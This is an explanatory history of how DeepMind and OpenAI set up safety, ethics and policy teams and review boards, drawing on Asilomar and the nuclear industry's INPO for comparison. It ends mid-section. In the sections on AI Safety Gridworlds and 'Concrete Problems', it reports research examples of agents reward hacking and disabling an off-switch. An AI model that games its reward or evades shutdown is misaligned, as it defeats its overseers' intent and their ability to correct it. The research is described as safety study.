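# Organisations with a long-term AI mission: how the first labs built safety and policy teams, and how those teams have been judged

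## Why a lab with a long-run mission had no model to copy

A long-run mission lab is an organisation that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and whose stated purpose is a good long-term outcome for humanity. The best-known examples are DeepMind, which began in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google; OpenAI, which began in San Francisco in 2015; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021. Their founders expected AI to change the world a great deal, for better or worse, and wanted to influence the outcome by building AI themselves. Hardly anyone had tried this before, so they had to work out what a safety team should do, who should sit on a board and what to promise in public.

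Much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes AGI more broadly as a system able to do most or all human tasks, which would include physical work. Neither definition includes a test, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

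Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, while safety work is meant to keep them from causing harm. Safety work includes alignment, or making systems pursue what their developers intend. The two overlap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. A policy team studies AI's effects on society, advises the lab on release and conduct, and deals with governments. Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Wiblin that policy staff would do much the same thinking as academics, but with a closer view of what developers were building.

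A norm is a rule of conduct that people expect one another to follow, even if no one has written it down or enforces it. Suppose one lab tests its models for dangerous uses before release. The practice becomes a norm if people at other labs come to expect it of every lab and complain when a competitor skips it.

### Universities, companies, charities and regulators

A university lab seems the closest model, but it offers little guidance on when to withhold a result that might be dangerous to publish. Its peers judge it by its papers, and its researchers publish nearly everything they find. University labs also rarely have to decide whether to release a system to millions of users.

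Corporate research labs do face that decision, and their parent companies judge them by products. They have lawyers and product-safety staff, who usually worry about harm to customers or to the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that market pressure and liability together push firms to guard against ordinary product accidents, but that markets do too little to make firms prevent catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and has an interest in the remedy he proposes, though his argument about markets doesn't depend on that remedy.

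An advocacy charity can put the long run first and say that nobody should build a certain technology, because it isn't building that technology and has no revenue from it to lose. A regulator can order a company to stop, but it develops nothing and often knows less than the firms it oversees. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, thought government inspectors would probably never match the oil industry's technical expertise, partly because the industry pays so much better. A lab with a long-run mission proposed to do research, sell the results, warn the public about them and restrain itself, all under one chief executive.

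One earlier organisation had a mission of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, backed by Brian and Sabine Atkins, started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its founders at first hoped to build a beneficial superhuman AI themselves, but the institute later concentrated on theoretical research into making such a system safe. It relied on donations and had no products to release, so its staff never had to weigh a launch date against a safety concern while a rival was catching up. Later labs could therefore learn little from its history about who should make that decision.

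MIRI looked for precedents. Its *New report* (2015) introduced a 67-page study by Katja Grace of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, which people often cite as a case of scientists acting early to prevent a danger. Grace wanted to find out whether that story was true and what it might teach about AI. Two years later, Brundage told Wiblin that AI policy still had no "clear models and case studies".

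### Who can stop a release

A lab that wants to constrain itself can use roughly four mechanisms: a team, a review body, a written commitment and a legal structure. They differ in who can stop a project or release, and in who can overrule or replace that person.

A safety or policy team is the easiest safeguard for a lab to set up. Its members can find a problem, write it up and argue about it, but they can't block a release unless someone has given them that power. The executives who want the release usually control the team's budget and computing power. Staff can also refuse the work, resign or go public. The threat to do so carries weight when their skills are scarce, but an employee who resigns can't threaten to leave again.

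A review body is a committee or board that examines the lab's decisions. It can only advise on a release, not stop it, unless it has a written veto, learns of the project early enough to use that veto, and has members whom the executives under review can't remove.

Written commitments work more indirectly. A lab might promise not to release a model with some dangerous ability until certain safeguards are in place. The promise isn't self-enforcing, but it makes a breach easier to see, because an employee can quote it in a meeting and a journalist can compare it with what the lab did. The lab can normally rewrite the promise, so the procedure for changing it is nearly as important as the wording.

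Legal structure has the most far-reaching effect because it determines who can dismiss the chief executive. A nonprofit board that controls a company may be able to do so without asking any investor. A public benefit corporation is a weaker arrangement. It is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This protects directors who turn down a profitable release, but doesn't require them to turn one down. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance the two. Even a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may find that it can't do so in practice, because staff and investors won't carry on without that person.

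All four devices operate inside the lab, and the people they are meant to restrain often help design them. In the two closest precedents, much of the restraining force came from outside.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to a June 1971 telephone call in which the microbiologist Robert Pollack objected to an experiment Paul Berg was planning at Stanford. Berg meant to join bacterial genes to those of a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. He consulted his peers, and in July 1974 he and a group of colleagues published an open letter asking scientists to halt two kinds of experiment. One put resistance genes into bacteria that lacked that resistance, and the other linked animal virus genes to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that can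 pass between bacteria (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Some scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on terms for starting again.

Donald Fredrickson turned those terms into guidelines, issued in June 1976. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists followed the guidelines out of professional obligation and fear of losing NIH money. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. Private laboratories didn't depend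 on NIH grants, but there were few of them, and other federal agencies used their own powers to make them comply.

Universities set up biosafety committees to apply the guidelines locally, and a national advisory committee sat above them. In 1979 the NIH eased the rules for work with the common gut bacterium *E. coli*, after such work had caused no harm, and made the researchers' own institutions responsible for enforcement. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) still required approval from the local committee, review by the national committee and approval from the NIH before some experiments could begin.

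Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule. The 1974 halt fits that model well, since no law or grant condition enforced it. The guidelines fit it less well, because a funder backed them. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought it a plain conflict of interest for one agency to both fund the research and regulate it. Asilomar's organisers also left biological weapons out of the discussion, as Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* points out, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main things an AI lab has to think about.

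The larger difference is who took part. Molecular biologists in the 1970s mostly worked in universities and nonprofit laboratories, relied on public money and reviewed one another's proposals. Anyone who broke the halt risked losing the good opinion of the people who would review their next grant, whereas a company that ignores a similar halt in AI may get ahead of its competitors.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

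The second precedent comes from nuclear power, an industry with competitors, customers and a lot of money at stake. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, because they reasoned that an accident at the worst of them could ruin them all.

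INPO is demanding for an industry self-regulator. According to the National Commission's 2011 description, a team of about 20, many on loan from other utilities, examined each site every two years in a process lasting five or six weeks. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

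Besides embarrassment, utilities face financial and regulatory pressure. They insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums for sites with good INPO grades and would quickly consider dropping any member that left INPO. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also take away a plant's licence. Both INPO and the NRC put pressure on the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner's response didn't satisfy them. The NRC ordered the plant to shut. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

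INPO also says, in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), that every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial plant is a member, that it can suspend members, and that it makes sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules. The National Commission credited INPO with helping to improve safety, but noted a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists that the industry pays for its own inspections.

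The arrangement has weak points that bear on AI. Trout notes that American law made nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident from 1975, yet they built no effective safety body of their own until after an accident. Every established utility is now a member of INPO, but newcomers may not join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others told him they might join later, and one of them, Oklo, which is supported by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to join within the year.

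*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, finds that those writing about domestic safety rules are quite optimistic that AI can borrow from nuclear power. Several of them want a single external body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. That proposal is for governments and was no use to a founder in 2010 or 2015, when nobody needed a licence to train or release a model. The labs' money came from wealthy backers, investors or a parent company, most of whom wanted the systems built. Insurance was no substitute for an external body, since as late as 2025 Trout found policies on sale only for small and medium product accidents.

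As an example of the missing leverage, Brundage suggested in his 2017 interview that developers might have to accept safety monitoring to get the latest breakthroughs or computing power, though he said he hadn't worked the idea out. The nearest thing that followed was the Frontier Model Forum, which several large AI companies founded in 2023, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that even with more effort from its members, a self-regulatory body can bind only the companies that join. It can't reach a developer that stays out or a person who downloads a model and modifies it.

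### Judging a lab before the results are in

Nuclear operators can also track safety by counting emergency reactor shutdowns, which are frequent enough to form a trend and usually do no harm to the public. When shutdowns became more common in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, INPO and the utilities took corrective measures, according to the NRC report. Similarly, a few years of harmless experiments gave the biologists grounds for relaxing the rules. A lab whose purpose is a good outcome for humanity over decades can't check its progress this way. By the time anyone knows whether its safety team or its board made the difference, it will be too late to redesign them, and a run of good years may only mean that the systems weren't yet capable of serious harm.

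People who want to judge the labs therefore use proxies. The simplest is headcount, the number of staff who do safety or policy work, but a company can inflate it by moving people between teams or widening its definition of safety. Computing power is more informative, because a lab can't use the same processors to run safety experiments and train its next product at the same time. Outsiders usually have to rely on the lab's own figure for how much computing power safety work receives.

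A veto is even better evidence, because a committee evidently has some power if it delays a profitable release and the delay holds. The absence of vetoes is much harder to interpret. Perhaps nothing dangerous came up, or managers dropped doubtful projects before the committee saw them, or the committee would never have dared to use a veto.

Critics also compare a lab's promises with its conduct. This is the easiest check for an outsider to make, but it favours labs that promise little or make vague promises. A lab that misses a hard standard it set itself can look worse than one that set none.

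Departures draw the most attention. Someone who quits over a safety dispute gives up a good salary to make the point, and may know things that no outsider does. But people leave companies for many reasons, some sign agreements that limit what they can say afterwards, and colleagues who saw the same events and stayed seldom explain why they stayed.

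## DeepMind and the ethics board promised by Google, from 2010

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London on 15 November 2010. His co-founders were Shane Legg, a New Zealander he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his schooldays. Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, that the company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a 2023 memo to staff, that many people in 2010 had thought general AI was far-fetched and decades away.

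The founders took the dangers seriously too. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He gave a range of about 5% to 50% for the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, but said nobody had a good estimate. Suleyman came from public policy. He had left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service and later worked for the mayor of London, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*.

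Some of the early money came from people with similar concerns. Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Institute's 2010 Singularity Summit because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, though Hodson reports that he worried more about AGI arriving late than about a robot uprising. *The control key* (2023), a TIME magazine article, reports that Hassabis visited Elon Musk's rocket factory and told him that a superintelligent machine might dispose of humanity. Musk thought about it for almost a minute, then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company. A few weeks later he described it to Larry Page, one of Google's founders.

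### A condition of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million to $650 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Neither company announced this. The public learned of it on 26 January from *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014), an article based on a leak to the technology news site The Information.

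The promise seems to have mattered to the sellers. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's bid hadn't been the best in purely financial terms (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, January 2017). DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board, which Tallinn described as neutral. He added that he hadn't been privy to the negotiations. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby's biography of Hassabis draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. That makes it a good source for what Hassabis thought, but a weaker one for disputes in which he took part.

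Outsiders had to guess the board's purpose. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (2014), the philosophers Lin and Selinger noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, including one with American military contracts. They wondered whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction, and thought the lack of information was feeding rumours.

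Google and DeepMind said very little more about the board. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* relayed a magazine profile in which the board was still in preparation. In January 2016, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis about it at a press conference on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Hassabis replied that he and his colleagues had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He said it was an internal board that discussed confidential matters and, for the moment, served mainly to educate its own members. He added that nothing major had happened that would warrant an announcement. The Guardian had asked both companies about the board many times since the sale, and this was the only on-the-record answer it received in three years.

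Suleyman was a little more open about the board. Nature World News (2016) reported him saying that it would focus on fully general learning systems and that the risks it had in mind were decades away. When someone asked him what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, he said he had asked Page the same question.

Later accounts describe only one meeting, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk lists Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman among the attendees. Musk's chief of staff told Isaacson that Musk left convinced the Google side had no intention of accepting limits on its power. Musk isn't a neutral witness, because he had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind and helped to found OpenAI a few months after the meeting. Still, his account is mostly compatible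 with what Hassabis said in January 2016. A board that had met only once could well have been educating its members and had nothing to announce, though it is harder to see how it was "progressing very well".

A year after that press conference, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that briefing them took a lot of time. This suggests the board's membership was still unsettled three years after the sale.

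### Who would control AGI

Hodson's 2019 article described a board with legal power. According to a person familiar with the transaction, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might be created. Google couldn't take over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. Another source, close to both companies, told Hodson that DeepMind's three founders all sat on the panel. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

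If Hodson's sources are right, the board was more powerful but less independent than the public had supposed. It could keep AGI away from Google, which no advisory committee could do. But Tallinn had described a neutral body that would oversee DeepMind, and a panel that includes all three founders is poorly placed to do that. It would be much better at protecting the technology from Google than at protecting people from DeepMind's own mistakes.

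DeepMind tried a different kind of oversight for its medical work. Suleyman ran DeepMind Health, which was developing an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the app needed patient records from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), he created an Independent Review Panel, which first met in June 2016. DeepMind published the members' names, among them Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Suleyman said the members would take no pay, sign no contract and be free to speak publicly. The panel was to meet four times a year and issue an annual public statement.

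Even this open panel had little power. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought it was more window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. They said he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, disagreed with Bracken and thought the members' freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

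In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind Health into its own new health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and Hodson thought the promise now looked broken. DeepMind replied that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that the change didn't allow Google to use the data in other products. The panel didn't prevent the transfer. Its members could comment publicly on DeepMind's conduct but had no say over who owned the division.

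### The end of the independence talks

DeepMind's founders also spent years trying to change the company's legal position inside Google. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources in May 2021, they wanted a structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control the AI they were working towards (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, 2021). Singh's summary of the same report, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), mentions a partial spin-out as another option. *Supremacy*, a 2024 book by Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's story, describes a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company".

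The talks failed, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, according to people familiar with the matter. He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Hodson describes an earlier panel that included the founders and could withhold AGI from Google. Outsiders did not have the deciding say on either body.

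The founders had negotiated from a weak position. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, after spending £200 million on staff, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, was its sole shareholder. Hodson thought Hassabis had two sources of leverage: the loyalty of researchers who might otherwise go to Facebook or Apple, and the publicity that successes like AlphaGo brought to Google. Both may help explain why Google left the lab largely alone for several years, but they evidently weren't enough to win it a new legal structure.

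### Why the board stayed out of sight

DeepMind cited confidentiality to explain the secrecy. That is a fair reason to keep minutes private, because a board on AGI would discuss unpublished research of great commercial value. But it doesn't explain why the members' names were secret, since a list of names reveals no research. Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, had a six-person ethics board whose members were publicly known. DeepMind itself named its health reviewers, even though the project they examined relied on patient records.

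Critics suspected Google because it had paid more than half a billion dollars for DeepMind, and a strong board might one day have barred it from using the most valuable thing the lab produced. The way the talks ended in 2021 supports this suspicion, but the earlier years support it less. Google apparently signed the Review Agreement before the sale, and Hodson wrote in 2019 that it hadn't yet interfered much with DeepMind. DeepMind's own people gave many of the evasive answers, and they had their own motive for saying little, because they worried that talk of AGI would alarm the public.

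It was also unclear when the board had to act, because the agreement covered AGI and nobody had settled how to recognise it. Suleyman thought the relevant risks were decades off, and Hassabis had nothing major to report. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, defended the delay on similar grounds. He told The Guardian that a committee on long-term questions should put doing its work well ahead of doing it quickly, and that he knew of no other case in which a small group had got a large buyer to accept such a mechanism.

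Of these explanations, the missing trigger best explains why the board hardly met, because without it the board had no case to decide. It also helps explain why Google could make the promise in 2014. Giving up control of AGI would not affect the company until AGI existed, and Google could apparently put any useful system short of AGI into its products without the board's consent. Google's interest in control probably mattered more later, when DeepMind's research was worth more and the founders wanted immediate legal independence. The secrecy about the members' names remains unexplained, unless the membership was never settled or the members were too close to the two companies to look independent.

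### Safety and ethics teams inside the lab

Meanwhile, from about 2016, a technical group at DeepMind that formed around Legg studied how learning systems go wrong. Some of its members worked with OpenAI researchers on a 2017 paper about learning from human preferences. That November the group published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds for testing software agents. In each world the agent earned a visible reward for reaching a goal, while a separate score, hidden from the agent, measured whether it had behaved as the researchers intended. For instance, an agent might collect its full reward by disabling an off-switch. Two standard learning methods did well on the visible reward but often badly on the hidden score.

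Work like this can show that a training method is unsafe before anyone uses it on something important. The group could use its scientific authority to persuade colleagues to change a design, but no public account shows that it had a vote on what DeepMind built or what Google sold.

Research on ethics and policy started smaller. Suleyman said in 2016 that Google was assembling academics, policy researchers, economists and lawyers to think about AI's effects, but only three or four people were working on it. In October 2017 DeepMind opened its Ethics & Society unit to study how AI affects society, with outside fellows and advisers. LittleSis, a database of influential people and organisations, lists Bostrom as an adviser and Christiana Figueres, the former United Nations climate diplomat, as a fellow. Unlike the promised board, the unit operated in public. But its purpose was research, and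 fellows could object to a project but had no power to halt it.

DeepMind did have an internal review that could stop papers from being submitted. Researchers told Hodson they had to fight through layers of approval before sending a paper to a journal or conference. But Hodson connected these checks with the company's careful handling of publicity, and they applied to papers, whereas the promised board was supposed to govern the technology itself.

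Suleyman, who had led the health work and pushed for the ethics board, announced in December 2019 that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

### The merger and the councils

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that quickly became popular. About five months later Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. Mallaby concluded that the incentives to release AI gradually had collapsed once consumers took to ChatGPT.

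Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind in the AI race. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. In a memo, he told staff that building more capable AI safely required greater speed and simpler decision-making. He also announced a new Scientific Board, under the research executive Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the unit's progress and direction. He did not mention an ethics board. Google DeepMind's published history of itself, which covers work from Atari games to protein structures, also omits the ethics board.

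Two internal councils now do the work closest to what Google promised in 2014. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding group that reviews research, projects and collaborations. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, chair the council. An AGI Safety Council led by Legg works alongside it on extreme risks from more powerful systems.

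The larger council has a practical advantage over the old board because it reviews current projects rather than waiting for AGI. But it is less independent of the lab. Executives run it, and it has none of the independent experts from other fields whom DeepMind's spokesperson called crucial in 2017. Ibrahim and King may be conscientious reviewers, but they answer to the same management as the people who want a project to go ahead. The council doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it has delayed or refused a project.

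Control of the lab moved further towards Google in 2026. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis can advise Kavukcuoglu on models and research in his new role. Pichai said the change would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI, which Hassabis wrote that he felt was "close at hand". If he is right about the timing, the situation that the Review Agreement was written for is approaching just as its best-known advocate has given up running the lab.

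Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that the change came amid growing staff pushback, with a flagship model months behind schedule and several senior researchers gone to competitors. Kavukcuoglu assured staff that the mission to build AI responsibly hadn't changed, and also asked for "absolute intention and velocity". Jeff Dean, a 27-year Google veteran, left at the same time to start a public benefit corporation, with Google as an investor. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted similar freedom while staying within Google.

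Responsibility staff have moved as well. Early in 2024, OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* relayed a report that Google was restructuring a small ethics review team in its global affairs organisation after the team had lost its leader. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form. That April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving other responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind to bring them closer to where colleagues built the models.

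In late August 2026 Google was reversing direction, moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move was part of a reorganisation due in early September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes worries that the team would lose access and independence and become less able to detect threats in new models.

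## OpenAI's first safety team, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a financial return. Fortune (2015) listed backers including Hoffman; Sam Altman and Jessica Livingston of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator; and Musk and Thiel, who had both invested in DeepMind. The backing came to $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in its first few years. Ilya Sutskever came from Google to direct the research, and Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI.

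The founders wanted to spread AI widely, but they also knew it might be dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research* quotes them as saying it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. Their statement exists in two versions. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it the day it was issued for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". OpenAI either edited the statement later or issued both versions.

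By the time it had 60 staff, OpenAI described its mission as building safe AGI and spreading its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Its 2015 statement had talked of sharing the AI rather than the benefits. Dario Amodei, who led the safety team, said in a July 2017 interview that "open" referred to sharing the benefits (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He thought people were wrong to assume that it meant open-source software. But he hadn't been there at the founding, and The Next Web had reported in 2015 that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share its patents publicly.

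Amodei named OpenAI's main donors in 2017 as Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gave through his foundation, Good Ventures. That year Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that works closely with Good Ventures, gave OpenAI a grant that came with a seat on OpenAI's board. The seat gave Open Philanthropy a vote on a board that answered to no shareholders, though the other directors could outvote it.

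### A team of two

Amodei had a doctorate in physics and had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before moving to Google. He joined OpenAI in July 2016 because he admired its researchers and thought it was a good place to work on safety alongside other AI research. In an interview a year later, when OpenAI had about 55 staff, he said the safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, who had studied theoretical computer science at Berkeley, and that a third person would start within weeks. Later in the interview he said three or four people were doing technical safety work.

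Amodei held safety applicants to the same standard in machine learning as everyone else. He told Wiblin that plenty of people in AI cared about safety, but that he couldn't find enough who were also very good at machine learning. He advised anyone curious about the job to pick a model from a recent paper, build it and try to get it working quickly, which was much like the test OpenAI gave its applicants. He cared less about degrees. Chris Olah, his collaborator at Google, had never gone to college. Amodei wanted even the researchers who doubted that machine learning could be made safe to know the subject well, so that they could explain their doubts and suggest an alternative.

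Most of Amodei's colleagues agreed that safety was worth thinking about, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. He tried to persuade them with papers. Some colleagues read one and saw what he had meant by safety research. Others thought it was ordinary machine learning and couldn't see the connection to AGI, so the team would write another. Amodei was relaxed about the chance that the work would turn out to have no bearing on safety. In that case, he would have spent the time on a different branch of machine learning, and people would have to tackle safety later.

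That attitude shaped how the team worked. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him that summer, records his view that safety research should be valuable as machine learning even to people who never think about the long term. Experiments that have to work today give researchers feedback, and Amodei was suspicious of research without feedback because he thought people fool themselves very easily.

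Safety and capabilities work also shared tools. Amodei had helped with Universe, an OpenAI project that let software agents play thousands of browser games. Colleagues wanted to use it to train more general agents, while Amodei wanted to train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and see how it misbehaved. Universe proved too awkward to use and OpenAI cut it back, but it produced one of his best-known examples of misbehaviour. An agent playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon full of targets and circled there collecting points, never finishing the race.

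The team also spent some time on strategy, mainly on how AI developers could avoid racing one another. OpenAI's safety researchers got on well with DeepMind's. Amodei had known some of DeepMind's founders for years, and he thought friendships and joint projects made conflict less likely because people could talk through a disagreement. He wasn't sure how this would work once there were many more developers. OpenAI included a promise of cooperation in its 2018 Charter.

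Amodei thought there might be a better than even chance that making AGI safe would be fairly straightforward, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He rejected the view, which he associated with MIRI, that catastrophe was the likely outcome. He told Wiblin that he wanted to stay at OpenAI until someone built AGI, but he left in 2020 with several colleagues.

### An agenda for systems that already existed

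"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out the team's research agenda in June 2016, before the team existed. Amodei was still at Google when he published it with Olah, Christiano and three others. Christiano was at Berkeley, and John Schulman was the only one of the six who worked at OpenAI.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that came from a badly designed system. They thought that debate about superintelligent machines had become too speculative to be useful, and they picked five problems that researchers could study in existing systems. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

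- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object it picks up.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
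- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in an office and uses the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

The problems have different causes. With side effects and reward hacking, the designers have given the robot the wrong goal. With scalable oversight, they may know the right goal, but it is impractical to check the robot against it often. In the last two cases, the goal is right and the problem comes from how the robot learns.

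The agenda suited a small team in a lab full of sceptics because each problem had a mild form in existing systems and a severe form in future ones. Amodei's example of distributional shift was a Google photo program that had learned mostly from pictures of white people and labelled a black person a gorilla. The severe form would be an AGI that had trained in a simulation and then broke things when its developers released it into the real world. A team could measure the mild form, try to fix it and improve the fix as systems became more capable.

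Amodei acknowledged a weakness in this plan. He thought very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems that nobody could study in weaker ones. He doubted that researchers could identify those problems in advance and preferred to start on the ones they could already see.

Other researchers took up the agenda. In 2017, DeepMind's researchers included side effects, distributional shift and safe exploration in the test worlds they built for *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They noted that OpenAI's own set of training environments contained only a few safety tasks, all in one simple pole-balancing game. Brundage, who had not yet joined OpenAI, told Wiblin in June 2017 that safety researchers had been able to describe the problem a few years earlier but had no concrete agenda, and that they now had several.

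### Training an agent on human preferences

The team's main result of 2017 was a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody can write down. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI developed it with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

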